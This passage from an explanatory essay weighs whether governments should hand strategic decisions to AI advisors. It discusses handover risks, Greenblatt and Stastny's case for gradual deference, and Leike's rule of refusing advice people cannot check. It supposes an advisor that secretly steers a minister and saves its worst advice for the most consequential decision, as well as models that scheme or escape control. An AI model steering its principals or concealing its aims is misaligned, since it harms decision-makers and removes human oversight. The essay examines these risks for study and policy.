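The early handover is best with these numbers, but small changes would reverse the result. If an agreement among rivals to slow down cut the outside danger to 10%, checking everything would be the safest option, with a 12% risk. If there were a 35% chance of losing control to the weaker system, handing over to it would be the worst option, with a 45% risk.

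The table also assumes that larger models are more likely to scheme, which nobody has established. Larger models might learn from fewer examples, so people could grade each example more carefully. The table treats a disaster next month as no worse than one next year, although a delay gives governments time to reach an agreement and rivals time to run into problems. It also assumes that the company is responsible, but an irresponsible one could use the same argument to justify a handover it wanted for commercial reasons. Greenblatt and Stastny say that a rushed handover would carry huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better.

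They also have no solution if a system good enough to rely on turns out to be much more powerful than people expect. A good strategist may need to learn from very few examples, as people do. A system that learned that efficiently and trained on far more experience than anyone has in a lifetime might quickly become superhuman at almost everything.

### Refusing advice that nobody can check

People could also stay below every threshold by refusing to act on advice they can't check. A government might use AI for proofs, tested software and finding documents, and leave decisions about alliances to its own officials. This is Leike's rule of discarding whatever people can't evaluate, applied to a whole state. It doesn't require anyone to guess an advisor's motives, and a government could adopt it today.

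Refusing advice means losing more good decisions as advisors improve. In the earlier example, the minister's own judgement was right in 55 of 100 strategic decisions. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the advisor was steering her, following its advice would give her 65 good decisions on average, so she would lose 10 by refusing.

Suppose that advisors improve until an honest one is right 90 times instead of 70, and a steering one serves her only 5 times instead of 20. Following the advisor would give her 81.5 good decisions on average, 26.5 more than if she refused it. She would do better to follow it even if she thought there was a 41% chance that it was steering her, compared with 30% before. A more capable advisor is worth following even when she is more suspicious of it, although she knows no more about its motives.

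This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but a steering advisor would save its worst advice for the most important decision. If it would use one of the hundred decisions to do as much harm as 300 ordinary mistakes, a 10% chance of that harm is an expected loss equal to 30 decisions, more than the 26.5 she gains by following its advice. Refusing the advice is therefore easier to defend for a decision that could ruin the country than for a hundred decisions with lower stakes.

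Refusing AI advice also gives less protection than it seems to, because an AI that only finds documents still chooses which ones the decision-maker reads. A government that refuses AI advice may face a rival that accepts it, and Greenblatt and Stastny expect that avoiding reliance on AI will become steadily less practical as systems improve.

They suggest deferring to AI on one kind of task at a time, with people making the strategic choices until later systems are good enough to take them over. The minister could rely on her advisor to compare budgets and summarise the treaty, after testing it on both, and decide about the alliance herself. For this to work, her officials would have to keep writing their own assessments of the neighbour, even in years when the advisor's were better.
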